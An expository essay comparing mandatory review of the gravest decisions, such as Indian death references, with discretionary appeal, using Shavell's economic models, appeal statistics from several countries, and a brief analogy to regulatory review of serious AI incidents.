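# Mandatory central review of the gravest decisions compared with discretionary appeal: effects on error and consistency

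## What mandatory review is and how it differs from appeal

Mandatory review is a check by a higher body that takes place in every case of a defined kind, without anyone asking for it. The classic example is capital punishment, where some countries forbid an execution until a higher court has reviewed the case and agreed. Most other decisions, in courts and in government offices, reach a higher body only when someone unhappy with the result appeals, and in many places that body can decline to hear the appeal. Lawyers have long argued about which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes and less unequal treatment. Regulators of artificial intelligence face the same choice in deciding which serious AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm, an outside body examines and at whose request.

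### One death sentence, three systems

Suppose a trial court sentences a man to death for murder and he does not appeal, perhaps because he is ill, has a bad lawyer, or would rather die than wait.

In India, a death sentence goes to the High Court even if the convicted person does not appeal. *Section 407 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (on the legal database Indian Kanoon), part of the country's code of criminal procedure, requires the trial court to send the proceedings to the High Court "forthwith" and bars the execution unless the High Court confirms the sentence. Indian lawyers call this a death reference. The Supreme Court of India explained in *Munna Pandey v. State of Bihar* (2023) how it differs from an ordinary appeal. In an ordinary appeal, the judges can stop once they have considered the convicted person's grounds and found them too weak. In a death reference, they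 must examine all the evidence and reach their own conclusion, and they may acquit someone who never appealed.

(They do not always do the work. In Pandey's own case the High Court in Patna had confirmed the death sentence. The Supreme Court of India found that it had overlooked serious contradictions in the prosecution witnesses' evidence, which the defence lawyer had failed to prove, and told it to decide the reference again. Pandey had by then spent more than nine years in jail.)

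In Japan, a death sentence becomes final unless it is appealed. Under the *Code of Criminal Procedure* (1948), in the Japanese Law Translation version, the defendant has 14 days to appeal, and the higher court must take the case if he does. His lawyer may file for him, but not against his clearly stated wish. The code's one protection against haste is that nobody sentenced to death can waive the appeal in advance. But a defendant who files an appeal can later withdraw it, and he cannot then appeal again.

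Some prisoners sentenced to death in Japan drop their appeals. Shinji Aoba, whom a Kyoto court sentenced to death in January 2024 for an arson attack that killed 36 people, appealed the next month and withdrew the appeal a year later. His lawyers objected that a death sentence should not become final on an impulse. Jiji Press's *Withdrawal of Appeal against Death Sentence Found Valid in KyoAni Case* reports that the Osaka High Court held the withdrawal valid in March 2026. The judge found that Aoba understood the decision and that a delusional disorder had hardly affected it. Agence France-Presse's *Japan's 'Twitter killer' drops death sentence appeal* (2020) reports that Takahiro Shiraishi, also sentenced to death, moved to drop the appeal his lawyers had filed. The Advocates for Human Rights, a campaign group, has listed the lack of a mandatory appeal among the defects that could let Japan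 execute an innocent person.

In the third system, the prisoner has to ask for review, and the court can refuse. India's Supreme Court formally works this way. Once a High Court has confirmed a death sentence, the prisoner normally needs the Supreme Court's permission, called leave, to appeal. The judges granted leave in *Aman Singh & Anr. v. State of Bihar* (2026). Sikora and Ghosh (2022), in *Death Penalty and the Indian Supreme Court (2007-2021)*, found three judgments in those fifteen years that refused condemned prisoners leave. They add that case law has made admission nearly obligatory in capital cases, even though the written rule leaves it to the court's discretion.

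A decision can reach a higher body by three routes. In *mandatory review*, review begins automatically by law. In an *appeal as of right*, a party may demand review, and the higher body must carry it out. In *discretionary review*, a party must request review, and the higher body may refuse. The *first decider* is the court, official or company that made the original decision, and the *reviewing body* is the higher court, board or agency that checks it.

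In practice, the same case can go through both routes. Pandey appealed and also had his case referred, as did the convicted men in *Aman Singh*. The Supreme Court of India (2024) describes a murder case that a trial court sent to the High Court of Madras for confirmation, as the statute required. The High Court acquitted the man in 2018, but he had also appealed. An acquittal like his is weak evidence for *mandatory* review, since the appeal alone might have produced it. Cases in which the prisoner does not appeal would be a clearer test, but they are much rarer.

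### A trap in the American literature

Much of the statistical research on appeals is American, and American scholars use "mandatory" differently. They call a court's jurisdiction mandatory when the court must hear an appeal *once somebody has filed it*. Heise, King and Heise (2017), in *State Criminal Appeals Revealed*, for instance, studied 2,080 first appeals by people convicted of felonies, from courts where "review was mandatory". All of them had chosen to appeal. Eisenberg and Miller (2009), in *Reversal, Dissent, and Variability in State Supreme Courts*, divided the work of state supreme courts into mandatory and discretionary in the same sense.

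Most of this research compares an appeal as of right with discretionary review. It offers little evidence about review that nobody requests. It also compares courts with different functions. First appeals exist mainly to correct errors, as Heise and colleagues point out, while a top court that picks its own cases mostly looks for points of law that need clarifying.

### What else a designer has to choose

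Who triggers the review is only one choice. Two systems can both have mandatory review and share little else.

Mandatory review requires a *severity threshold*, above which a higher court must review the case. India sets it at the death sentence, so a murderer sentenced to life imprisonment has to file an appeal himself if he wants review. Japan's ban on advance waiver of appeal covers life sentences as well as death sentences. In both countries the trial court controls whether the rule applies, because its sentence determines whether the case meets the threshold.

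Reviewing bodies also differ in the evidence they may consider. Some see only the record that the first decider compiled, while others can look for more. *Section 408 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023*, the next provision of the Indian code, lets the High Court order a further inquiry or hear new evidence on any point that bears on guilt. Japanese law is stricter. An appellant must normally argue from the existing record and can introduce outside evidence only after showing that unavoidable circumstances kept it out of the trial, although the judges may examine further facts on their own initiative.

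This matters a good deal when the first decider's file is incomplete. In 2006 an Indian trial court sentenced six men to death for a robbery in which five people died. The Bombay High Court, hearing the reference, ordered more evidence, which revealed that a surviving eyewitness had picked four people other than the accused out of the police photographs. The prosecution had held this back. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Ankush Maruti Shinde and Others v. State of Maharashtra* (2019), the High Court disregarded the identification on a point of evidence law, confirmed three of the death sentences and reduced the other three to life imprisonment.

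The same case illustrates another choice, whether review can only soften a decision or can also make it harsher. Neither Japanese nor Indian courts may increase a sentence on the convicted person's own appeal, but they may do so if the prosecution appeals. In 2009, on an appeal by the State of Maharashtra, the Supreme Court restored the death sentence for the three men whom the High Court had spared, though they had had no chance to be heard. The risk of a harsher sentence can deter people from seeking review, but only where review is optional. The issue hardly arises on a death reference, since the sentence is already the heaviest there is.

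The last difference concerns suspension of the sentence. In India, a death sentence automatically has no effect by statute until the High Court confirms it, whereas at the Supreme Court stage the judges in *Aman Singh* had to order a stay of execution. Suspension protects against irreversible harm but causes delay, and it is seldom complete because the prisoner stays in custody throughout.

Because the law starts the review in India, the parties cannot waive it by agreement. In a case that *Munna Pandey* quotes at length, a High Court reduced a death sentence to life imprisonment largely because the defence lawyer asked for sympathy and the prosecutor did not object. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2012, holding that a High Court may not cut a reference short by relying on a concession from either side's lawyer.

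### Errors in two directions

The first decider in a grave case can err in two ways. It can impose a grave measure that the case does not warrant, as when a court condemns an innocent man, or fail to impose one that the case warrants, as when a court acquits a murderer. The Supreme Court of India recognizes both errors in *Munna Pandey*, which says justice requires that the innocent escape punishment and the guilty do not.

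A body that reviews only severe outcomes can catch only severe measures that were wrongly imposed. A court that decides 100 murder cases might sentence ten people to death, two of them wrongly, and acquit three guilty people, making five errors. A flawless body that reviewed every death sentence would correct the two wrongful sentences but none of the wrongful acquittals, however many there were, because acquittals never reach it. A flawed body can do worse, because each time it frees someone who was rightly convicted, it adds the kind of error it does not review.

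Discretionary appeal has the advantage that it can reach cases that ended too leniently. Prosecutors in Japan may appeal, and Indian law allows appeals against acquittals, so someone has both a reason and a means to challenge these outcomes. A mandatory system could cover them too, but it would have to select cases by the type of event (every killing, for example, whatever the verdict) instead of the severity of the outcome, which would mean reviewing far more cases.

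### Consistent and wrong

Decisions are inconsistent when cases that are alike in every way that should matter get different outcomes. Inconsistency is distinct from error, and correcting it can make errors more common.

Suppose two judges have identical files, and the law, correctly applied, calls for life imprisonment. Judge A passes a death sentence and Judge B gives life, so the decisions are inconsistent and half of them are wrong. If a higher court notices the mismatch and instructs both judges to follow A, the decisions become consistent but all of them are wrong. Instructing both to follow B would correct both faults, but the court cannot tell from the mismatch alone which judge is right.

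Inconsistency does put a floor under the number of errors. If a third of judges would choose death on a given file and two thirds would choose life, and only one answer is right, then at least a third of the decisions are wrong, whichever answer that is. (If the law leaves room for both answers, the floor disappears, though the prisoners may still feel hard done by.)

In practice, it is hard to find cases that are really alike. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), in *SPC Incorporates Reform of Death Penalty Review into New Five Year Program* (2006), relayed official figures that China's Supreme People's Court had commuted 22% of the death sentences it had reviewed since 2003, and provincial high courts 38%. The gap may reflect different standards or different cases. Sikora and Ghosh argue that no two crimes or offenders are the same, so they look for inconsistency in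 the *process* instead, examining whether judges go through the same steps and weigh the same kinds of facts. That is easier to observe, but it doesn't establish whether outcomes are consistent, because judges who follow identical steps can still reach very different decisions.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The *reversal rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewing body changes. The *error rate* is the share of all decisions, reviewed or not, that are wrong by some stated standard. Only the reversal rate is easy to count, and people often mistake it for the error rate. The two differ partly because of the *selection effect*, which means that the cases that come up for review are not a fair sample of all cases. In the American data of Heise and colleagues, defendants who asked a top court for discretionary review won in 2.8% of cases, and those whom the court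 agreed to hear won in 44.9%. Neither figure is the share of convictions that were wrong. Mandatory review removes the selection effect above its threshold, because every case there is reviewed. But the reviewing body still makes mistakes, and it reverses some decisions for reasons other than a wrong result. For example, Pandey's case counts as a reversal, although the Supreme Court did not say whether he was guilty.

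The six men in the robbery case show how misleading a count of rulings can be. In 2009, a count would have recorded three death sentences upheld and three lenient sentences corrected. The Supreme Court recalled that whole judgment in 2018, and the next year, ThePrint reported, it cleared the way for all six to go free. Wrongly upheld sentences can stand for much longer. Iwao Hakamada, whom a Japanese court condemned in 1968, won an acquittal at a retrial only in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Japan* (2025). His was the fifth Japanese death penalty case to go to a retrial, and the earlier ones had all ended in acquittal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Japan to Hold Retrial for Decades-Old Death Sentence* (2023). Even specialists blur the distinction between errors and reversals. *A Broken System* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000) has "Error Rates in Capital Cases" in its subtitle,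 but it is a study of 4,578 capital appeals, which can reveal only the errors that a court recognised.

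## What formal models of appeal predict

Because the reversal rate is a poor guide to error, some economists have used formal models to compare appeal with automatic review. They make assumptions about how many decisions are wrong and how people behave, then work out what each arrangement would achieve. The results depend heavily on these assumptions, above all on how well the losing party can tell that a decision was wrong.

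### Losing parties as informants

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Steven Shavell, 1995) makes the best-known argument for leaving review to the parties. A legal system can reduce mistakes by spending more on trials or by adding a higher court. Better trials cost money in every case, including those that would have been decided correctly anyway. A higher court costs money only in the cases that reach it, and if losing parties can tell when the trial court was wrong, those will mostly be the cases that need correcting. Shavell therefore thinks the losing party should start the review, not the higher court, which knows nothing about a case until it opens the file.

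Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives a numerical example. Suppose a higher court reverses 80% of the wrong decisions it hears and 30% of the right ones, and that winning is worth $100,000 to the loser. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to a victim of error and $30,000 to someone who deserved to lose. If an appeal costs $50,000, only the victims of error will appeal. If it costs $10,000, everyone will, but the state can deter those who deserved to lose by adding a $40,000 fee. If it costs $100,000, nobody will appeal, but a $50,000 subsidy will bring back only the victims of error. Economists call this sorting *separation*. Some fee or subsidy can always produce it, as long as the court is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one.

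With separation in place, the higher court is worth having if the harm from an uncorrected error exceeds the cost of an appeal plus the expected harm from errors the court misses. In Shavell's example, an error does $500,000 of harm and an appeal costs society $150,000. The court misses one error in five, which adds an average of $100,000 in harm, so each error costs society $250,000 instead of $500,000.

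Separation also keeps right decisions away from a court that would wrongly reverse 30% of them, a protection that mandatory review gives up. If 100 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, a court with these reversal rates would correct 80 errors and create 270 new ones by reviewing all 1,000. Shavell chose the percentages for illustration, and a real court may be far more careful, but when most decisions are right to begin with, reviewing all of them risks creating more errors than it corrects.

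The argument assumes that losing parties recognise errors, and that the cost of appealing is at the right level or the state can adjust it. Shavell accepts that parties will sometimes misjudge and that appeals will separate wrong decisions from correct ones imperfectly. He also assumes that judges draw no conclusion from the fact that someone has appealed, which his first critic challenged.

### Would judges simply reverse everything?

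If only victims of error appeal, a judge who knows this should reverse every appealed decision and need not read the file, because the appeal itself proves the error. But if every appeal succeeds, people who deserved to lose will start appealing too, and appeals will no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, called this the most damaging flaw in the model. Shavell had suggested that procedural rules should forbid judges to reason this way. Schwartz replied that a judge with an actual appeal in front of her would have no incentive to obey.

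Schwartz also thought Shavell's comparison of appeals with better trials was lopsided, because it let people choose whether to appeal but took the flow of lawsuits as given. If more accurate trials also discouraged bad claims, improving trial accuracy would be worth more than Shavell allowed.

In his *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), Shavell reported that teachers of civil procedure he had asked agreed that it would look unseemly for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for her judgment, and that a higher court might even reverse her for it. He also pointed out that even if only people with good claims sued, and always won, courts could still get the damages or the punishment wrong.

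Shavell seems right that judges don't treat an appeal as proof of error, though perhaps for a reason that weakens his theory. According to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), about three-quarters of American appeals fail, so no sensible judge would assume that an appealed decision was wrong. But this failure rate means that either many appellants deserved to lose or the courts miss many errors. Neither fits his 1995 model, in which appeals separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Mandatory review avoids Schwartz's problem of judges inferring error from the appeal itself, because a case is reviewed whether or not anyone thinks it was wrongly decided.

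### The threat of appeal

The 1995 argument is about correcting errors after they happen. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, asked how the prospect of an appeal changes the original decision. In this model, a decision is a number, such as an award of damages, and the first decider prefers a number other than the correct one. One party wants a higher number and the other a lower one, and both know the correct number. An appeal costs each of them the same amount, and the higher court always corrects a wrong decision. So a party appeals only if the decision errs against him by more than the cost of appealing.

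Suppose the correct award is $100,000, an appeal costs $10,000, and the judge would like to award $60,000. The plaintiff would appeal any award under $90,000 and end up with $100,000, so the judge awards $90,000. The threat of appeal removes three-quarters of the error without anyone paying for an appeal.

A judge who leaned the other way would award $110,000, so awards in two identical cases could still differ by $20,000. In this model the largest possible difference is twice the cost of an appeal, so cheaper appeals make decisions more consistent as well as more accurate. Shavell's book has little else on consistency beyond the argument that a higher court could harmonise the law on its own initiative, because conflicting interpretations are obvious. That may be true of rulings on points of law, but inconsistent sentences are less obvious, because someone has to compare the files to notice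 that similar cases ended differently.

Shavell compared the threat of appeal with random checks and concluded that either system could be better. Random checks always cost something, because an inspector who cannot tell in advance which decisions are bad has to examine good ones too. But with a stiff enough penalty, they can push the judge all the way to $100,000, whereas the threat of appeal leaves him $10,000 short. Mandatory review amounts to a check on every decision. In the model, it is better than appeal when the error that remains under the threat of appeal does more harm than a review costs.

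The free discipline disappears once the assumptions loosen. If judges cannot predict who will appeal, some appeals take place, and they may cost more than they are worth. If only one party can appeal, nothing restrains errors in that party's favour. And if the higher court can refuse appeals, the threat weakens. In one of Shavell's examples the correct decision is 10, the judge would like 2, and an appeal as of right holds him to 8. When the court may turn away appeals that cost more than they achieve, he drops to 6.54, and society is worse off. (In another example he drops all the way to 2 and society gains, because the errors mattered so little.)

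There is some evidence that judges respond to the threat of appeal. Using case records from a German trial court, Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, found that easily observed features of a case predict whether it will be appealed, and that judges put in less effort when an appeal is unlikely. People who seldom appeal may therefore get worse decisions as well as fewer corrections. Mandatory review would at least stop judges from guessing which cases will go unreviewed.

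The prospect of appeal could make trial judges either more or less careful. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) models a judge who dislikes both doing harm and being reversed. Suppose an uncorrected error causes him 10 units of distress, a reversal causes 2, and the higher court corrects 60% of errors. Without appeals, each error causes him 10 units. With them, it causes 5.2 on average, so he has less reason to take care. For a judge with the opposite priorities, appeals raise the distress from 2 units to 6.8, so he works harder. *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018) presents a model, also tested in the laboratory, in which appeals raise effort when the higher court's accuracy depends strongly on the trial judge's work.

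### When a preliminary look is worth its cost

Shavell's 2010 paper compares direct appeal with discretionary review, in which the court takes a quick look at a case before deciding whether to hear it. It assumes that the losing party has a rough idea of his chances and that the court's quick look gives a more accurate estimate. In the main example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, the quick look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The quick look reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10%, which is too low to justify a full appeal, or 90%, which is high enough.

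If the party's initial estimate is below 23%, society does best if the case ends there, because the look would probably be wasted. Above 69%, a direct appeal is best, because the court would probably hear the case after the look anyway. Between those two figures, discretionary review is best. At 50%, for example, a direct appeal gains society $25,000 on average and discretionary review gains $42,500, because half the time the look saves the cost of a full appeal.

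Parties do not have quite the right incentives to choose between these routes. Someone who pays only $40,000 of the $100,000 cost will find an appeal worthwhile if the chance of success is above 16%, but if direct appeal were the only route, an appeal would be socially worthwhile only above 40%. Parties can also appeal too little, because they do not count the benefits a reversal may have for other people. Shavell still thinks the best starting point is to let parties choose either route, an option he found in no existing legal system.

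Shavell's 2009 version of *On the Design of the Appeals Process* notes that the thresholds fall as cases become more important. If a reversal were worth $1 million in the example above, even a 10% chance of one would cover the cost of a full appeal. The quick look would then save no money, and every case with a better chance should go straight to a full hearing. So for the gravest decisions, the model gives a good reason to remove the court's power to refuse an appeal. Whether to remove the party's choice to appeal as well depends on how many errors go unappealed.

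### What the extra corrections cost

Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The parties appeal 70 of the wrong decisions and 90 of the right ones. Each review costs 20 units, and review corrects 60% of the wrong decisions it examines. Assume for now that it never changes a right decision to a wrong one.

Those 160 reviews cost 3,200 units and correct 42 errors. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions costs 20,000 units and corrects 60. The 18 extra corrections cost 16,800 units between them, or about 933 each, so mandatory review pays only where an error does more harm than that. The price is high because only 30 of the 840 decisions that nobody appealed are wrong. (The reversal rate, meanwhile, falls from 26% to 6%. Anyone who judged the two systems by that figure would conclude that mandatory review was achieving less.)

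The answer depends heavily on how many victims of error appeal. The table holds appeals against right decisions at 90 and varies only the number of appeals against wrong ones.

| Wrong decisions appealed, out of 100 | Errors corrected through appeals | Extra errors corrected by mandatory review | Cost of each extra correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 54 | 6 | 2,733 |
| 70 | 42 | 18 | 933 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 573 |
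| 30 | 18 | 42 | 419 |
| 10 | 6 | 54 | 333 |

In the bottom row, people appeal one in ten wrong decisions and one in ten right ones. Their choices therefore don't help identify errors, and Shavell's argument for letting them choose no longer holds.

Wrongful reversals reduce the advantage of mandatory review. If the reviewing body wrongly reverses 1% of the right decisions it sees, mandatory review creates nine new errors and appeals create about one. Mandatory review then leaves about 10 fewer errors than appeals do, down from 18, at roughly 1,700 units per error avoided. If the body wrongly reverses more than about 2.2% of right decisions, mandatory review leaves more errors than appeals do, regardless of budget. At 5%, it leaves 85 errors, compared with 62 or 63 under appeals.

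This counts every error equally, which is hard to defend when one kind results in death. Suppose the body changes 5% of right decisions to wrong ones, but wrongly softening a sentence does a tenth as much harm as letting a wrong one stand. Mandatory review is then worthwhile again if letting a wrong decision stand does more than about 1,200 units of harm. It therefore makes most sense where a wrongful reversal is much less serious than the error that review is meant to prevent, most obviously a wrongful execution.

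The example also holds the number of original errors at 100. If first deciders became careless because they relied on mandatory review, an increase from 100 to 145 errors would eliminate its advantage over appeals.

### People who cannot appeal

In Shavell's models, a losing party appeals if the chance of reversal, multiplied by the gain from it, exceeds the cost of appealing. Any part of this calculation can prevent an appeal against a mistaken decision. Some people do not know that a decision rested on a mistake, or that anyone made a decision about them at all. For example, someone harmed by an AI system may not realise that one was involved. Others know but cannot afford to appeal. A condemned prisoner who would rather die than wait gains nothing by winning. The dead cannot appeal, and their relatives may lack standing, the legal right to bring a case.

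The case for automatic review is strongest when the person affected is resigned or dead, because subsidies and good advice help only those who lack money or information. Shavell recognised this difficulty in 2006, when he considered extending the idea of appeal beyond the courts. A complaint can discipline a decision-maker only if someone else knows what he did, can show it convincingly to a higher authority and has a motive to speak up. Shavell noted that one of these conditions is often missing, for instance because a manager can punish an employee who complains.

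*The Economics of Appeals* models what litigants give up by appealing, and predicts that, among people able to appeal, convicted defendants will tend to do so and civil plaintiffs will be reluctant. If so, death sentences are a slightly odd choice for mandatory review, since most condemned prisoners have strong reasons to appeal without it. Harmed people seeking redress may need mandatory review more. The right to appeal does not necessarily help the weaker side, either. In Friehe and Wohlschlegel's model (*Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, 2019), the possibility of appeal makes the favourite more likely to win, because the favourite has more reason to invest effort in the first hearing.

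Unequal access to appeal also creates inconsistency, because people who suffered the same mistake get different outcomes depending on whether they could appeal. The 1,000 decisions could fall into two equal groups, each with 50 wrong decisions and 45 appeals against right ones. If people in one group have lawyers and appeal 45 of their wrong decisions, while people in the other appeal only 25, the total number of appeals against wrong decisions is still 70. But appeals correct 27 errors in the group with lawyers and 15 in the group without, whereas mandatory review corrects 30 in each.

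Mandatory review need not cover both groups. Extending it only to people without lawyers would produce 15 of the 18 extra corrections, at a cost of 573 units each. The other three, among people who already appeal nearly everything, would cost 2,733 units each. Who can appeal may therefore matter as much as how grave the decision is. A reviewing body could also look for signs of error other than complaints. For instance, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) models an auditor who uses signals such as an AI system's stated confidence to choose which of its decisions to check.

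### Deciding just below the line

A severity threshold lets the first decider avoid review by stopping just short of it. Shavell's 2006 model has no severity threshold, but its judges face the same temptation, as when a judge awards $90,000 because $89,000 would bring an appeal. The temptation is useful in that model because the point at which an award brings an appeal depends on the correct decision, so avoiding appeal keeps the judge close to that decision. A severity threshold is set by the legislature and does not depend on the correct decision in the case, so a judge who stays below it may be moving towards that decision or away from it.

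A simple model might have a ten-point scale of severity, with automatic review from 8 upwards, and a judge who dislikes review about as much as missing the right answer by one point. If he thinks a case deserves 8.5, he will choose 7.9 to avoid review. If he thinks it deserves 9.5, he will choose 9.5 and accept review. Across many such judges, decisions would cluster just under 8 and thin out just above it, a pattern researchers could look for in sentencing records.

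Some of this may do good, since a judge with doubts might impose a life sentence instead of death. But if he doubts the defendant's guilt, the compromise could also do harm, because an innocent defendant would escape execution but, in India, lose the automatic review that might have acquitted him. The reversal rate for death sentences would probably also fall, because the weakest cases would no longer go to the High Court for automatic review, and trial courts would appear to have improved.

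Random checks of cases below the threshold for mandatory review would make it riskier for a judge to avoid review, but the checks have to be frequent or carry a heavy penalty. By the formula in Shavell's monitoring model, if a judge gains one unit from a wrong decision and inspectors check a tenth of cases, the penalty has to exceed nine units to deter him. If they check half, a penalty above one unit is enough. A judge would find it harder to avoid review if the threshold depended on the event, such as a death, than if it depended on the sentence he imposes.

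However, a judge who trusts the higher court to catch his mistakes, like the conscientious judge in the model by Chopard and colleagues, may pass a death sentence he has doubts about because he knows someone else will check it.

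## Mandatory and chosen review side by side

How well the models describe real courts depends on who appeals and how many errors judges catch. Researchers have studied this by comparing cases that a higher court had to hear with cases it chose to hear in the same period. In most of these studies, someone had appealed in every case. Courts reverse a far larger share of the cases they choose to hear, but people who need permission to appeal win much less often overall because courts turn most of them away.

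### Two ways to count the same appeals

Eisenberg and Miller examined 7,055 cases that American state supreme courts decided with written opinions in 2003. About half were appeals as of right, and the courts reversed 28.1% of those, compared with 51.6% of the cases they had chosen to hear. Heise and colleagues note that the reversal rates in non-capital criminal cases were 28% and 49%. The chosen cases also seem to have been harder, since at least one judge dissented in 26.7% of them, compared with 18.8% of the appeals as of right.

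The gap in reversal rates between mandatory and chosen review remained after Eisenberg and Miller controlled for state and case type, but the rates differed even more between states. In chosen cases, they ranged from 31% in Ohio to 88% in Texas. Among courts that heard many appeals as of right, reversal rates in those appeals ranged from 9% in the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals to 68% in Arizona. A national average is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular court reverses.

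Heise and colleagues studied people who asked for review, including those the courts turned away. Their 3,505 felony appeals came from a national sample of cases decided in 2010. They excluded capital cases, which have different success rates, and appeals by prosecutors.

| Defendants | Number | Won | Share who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appeal as of right | 2,080 | 309 | 14.9% |
| Everyone who asked a top court for discretionary review | 1,425 | 40 | 2.8% |
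| Those whom the top court agreed to hear | 89 | 40 | 44.9% |

The last two rows describe the same 40 successful defendants. As a share of the cases that the top courts agreed to hear, their success rate is three times that of first appeals. As a share of everyone who asked, it is about a fifth. (California lowers the second figure a good deal. It supplied 571 of the requests, and only two succeeded. In the other states, 38 of 854 did, or 4.4%.)

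"Won" here covers any change in the defendant's favour, even a small adjustment to one of several sentences. First appeals that challenged a sentence succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the rest, so many of the wins probably concerned the punishment rather than the defendant's guilt.

The same data suggest that Eisenberg and Miller would have found lower reversal rates if they had included cases without written opinions. In first appeals, defendants won 21.5% of the cases in which the court wrote a full opinion and 6.5% of the others. Courts have more to explain when they overturn a decision, so written opinions overrepresent reversals.

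### Why choosing cases raises the rate

Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions, of which 150 are wrong, and a reviewing body corrects four out of five errors in the cases it examines. If it reviews all 1,000, it corrects 120 errors and has a reversal rate of 12%. If it picks 100 cases, half of them wrongly decided, it corrects 40 errors and has a reversal rate of 40%. The higher reversal rate makes the second body look much more active, but it leaves 110 errors uncorrected, compared with 30 under full review.

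The table adds two extreme cases, a body that picks at random and one that picks perfectly.

| Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Errors corrected | Reversal rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 150 | 120 | 12% | 30 |
| 100, picked with some skill | 50 | 40 | 40% | 110 |
| 100, picked at random | 15 | 12 | 12% | 138 |
| 100, picked perfectly | 100 | 80 | 80% | 70 |

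The first and third rows have the same reversal rate, although one body corrects ten times as many errors. Even a body that picks cases perfectly leaves more than twice as many errors uncorrected as full review does, because it hears only 100 cases and there are 150 errors. Choosing cases is also unfair to the people whose cases the body declines. In the second row, 40 of the 150 people who suffered an error get a remedy, and some of the other 110 presumably had cases just as strong.

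Choosing which cases to review saves work. The skilled picker corrects one error for every 2.5 cases it reviews, compared with one for every 8.3 under full review. Full review corrects 80 more errors but takes 900 more reviews.

The example leaves out wrongful reversals. Including them would weaken the case for full review, which exposes all 850 correct decisions to possible reversal, compared with only 50 under the skilled picker.

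Parties select cases too. One economic theory predicts that about half of all appeals will succeed, because the parties settle or drop cases whose outcome they can predict, leaving only the close ones. Eisenberg, Fisher and Rosen-Zvi (2011), in *Israel's Supreme Court Appellate Jurisdiction*, point out that no study of large numbers of appeals has found a success rate of 50%. Higher courts uphold most decisions. If every case were appealed, Eisenberg et al. would expect higher courts to uphold about 80%, partly because they defer to trial judges and partly because legal experts agree about that often.

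If that rough guess is right, a body that must review every decision might change a fifth of them even if far fewer were wrong, because when two competent judges disagree about a close case, the second to decide isn't necessarily right.

### One court with both kinds of case

In Israel the same judges hear both kinds of appeal, so differences between states cannot explain the results. If the accused faces more than seven years in prison, the case starts in a district court, and either side can appeal to the Supreme Court as of right. Less serious cases start in a magistrates' court and go to a district court on appeal. A further appeal to the Supreme Court needs that court's permission.

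Eisenberg and colleagues analysed 3,562 decisions from 2006 and 2007. Among criminal cases with a clear result, the court reversed 325 of 1,348 appeals as of right, or 24.1%. It granted 47 of 897 requests for permission to appeal and reversed 21 of those cases, which is 44.7% of the cases it agreed to hear and 2.3% of all requests. In civil cases, the court reversed 32.9% of appeals as of right and 68.5% of the cases it agreed to hear, and 11.0% of requests led to a reversal.

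The 2.3% probably overstates the harm from letting the court refuse cases. All of those cases had already been appealed in a district court, which had presumably corrected many of the errors. No higher court had reviewed the cases appealed as of right, which also involved more serious charges.

The judges often formed a view of the cases they refused. A leading Israeli precedent holds that permission to appeal should depend on the wider importance of the question, whether or not the lower court answered it correctly. Yet in 675 of the 850 criminal refusals, the court added that it would have upheld the decision anyway. If those refusals count as reviews, the court examined 722 cases and reversed 21, a reversal rate of 2.9% instead of 44.7%.

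These refusals resemble the quick look in Shavell's model, so discretionary review in Israel seems less neglectful than the refusal rate suggests. However, a count of outcomes cannot show how many errors the judges missed by looking only briefly.

The Israeli figures also combine errors against defendants with errors in their favour, because prosecutors there can appeal against acquittals and light sentences. Prosecutors filed about 14% of the criminal appeals as of right but only about 1% of the requests for permission, so some of the 325 reversals will have left defendants worse off. An older study by Shachar and Gross, which Eisenberg and colleagues cite, covered Israeli cases published between 1948 and 1994. Prosecutors won 70.1% of their criminal appeals, and defendants won 34.9% of theirs. Prosecutors can choose to appeal only strong cases, while a defendant facing years in prison has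 reason to appeal even a weak one.

### A first appeal that the court can refuse

A fairer test would compare mandatory first appeals with discretionary first appeals. In 2010, people convicted of crimes in Virginia had no appeal as of right, so the state's Court of Appeals could decline to hear their cases. Heise and colleagues excluded Virginia from their main analysis for that reason, but they report in a footnote that defendants there won 2.7% of 113 cases.

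That is three people, whereas about 17 would have won at the national rate for first appeals as of right. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and an earlier appeal cannot explain it because there had not been one. Virginia's trial courts may have made fewer mistakes, or its appeal judges may have been unusually reluctant to interfere. But in Florida and California, the two states with the most first appeals as of right, the success rates were 10.4% and 19.3%, so Virginia's would be low even for a strict state. This small comparison is better evidence than the large ones that a power to refuse appeals leaves some people without a remedy they would otherwise get, though it cannot establish how many of them deserved one.

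A change of rule within a single court would hold even more constant, and Taiwan has tried one.

### Review that nobody asks for

Psychiatric detention comes closer to fully mandatory review. Some patients held in hospital against their will are too ill, frightened or poorly informed to challenge the decision, and several countries arrange a review that does not require the patient to request it.

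South Korea introduced an early national check on involuntary admissions in 2018. Hospitals report the cases, and committees at five national mental hospitals examine them about one month after admission. Under the previous law, there was no formal national review for the first six months. According to *A Review of the Admission System for Mental Disorders in South Korea*, the committees ordered the discharge of 573 of 36,096 patients (1.6%) between July 2018 and June 2019. The most common reason, in about a fifth of these cases, was that someone had used illegal force to bring the patient in.

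A rate of 1.6% would look poor for a court that chose its cases, but for a body that reviews every admission, it may mean either that most admissions met the legal test or that the committees were too trusting. In either case, 573 people left hospital, some of them perhaps months earlier than they would have under the old law.

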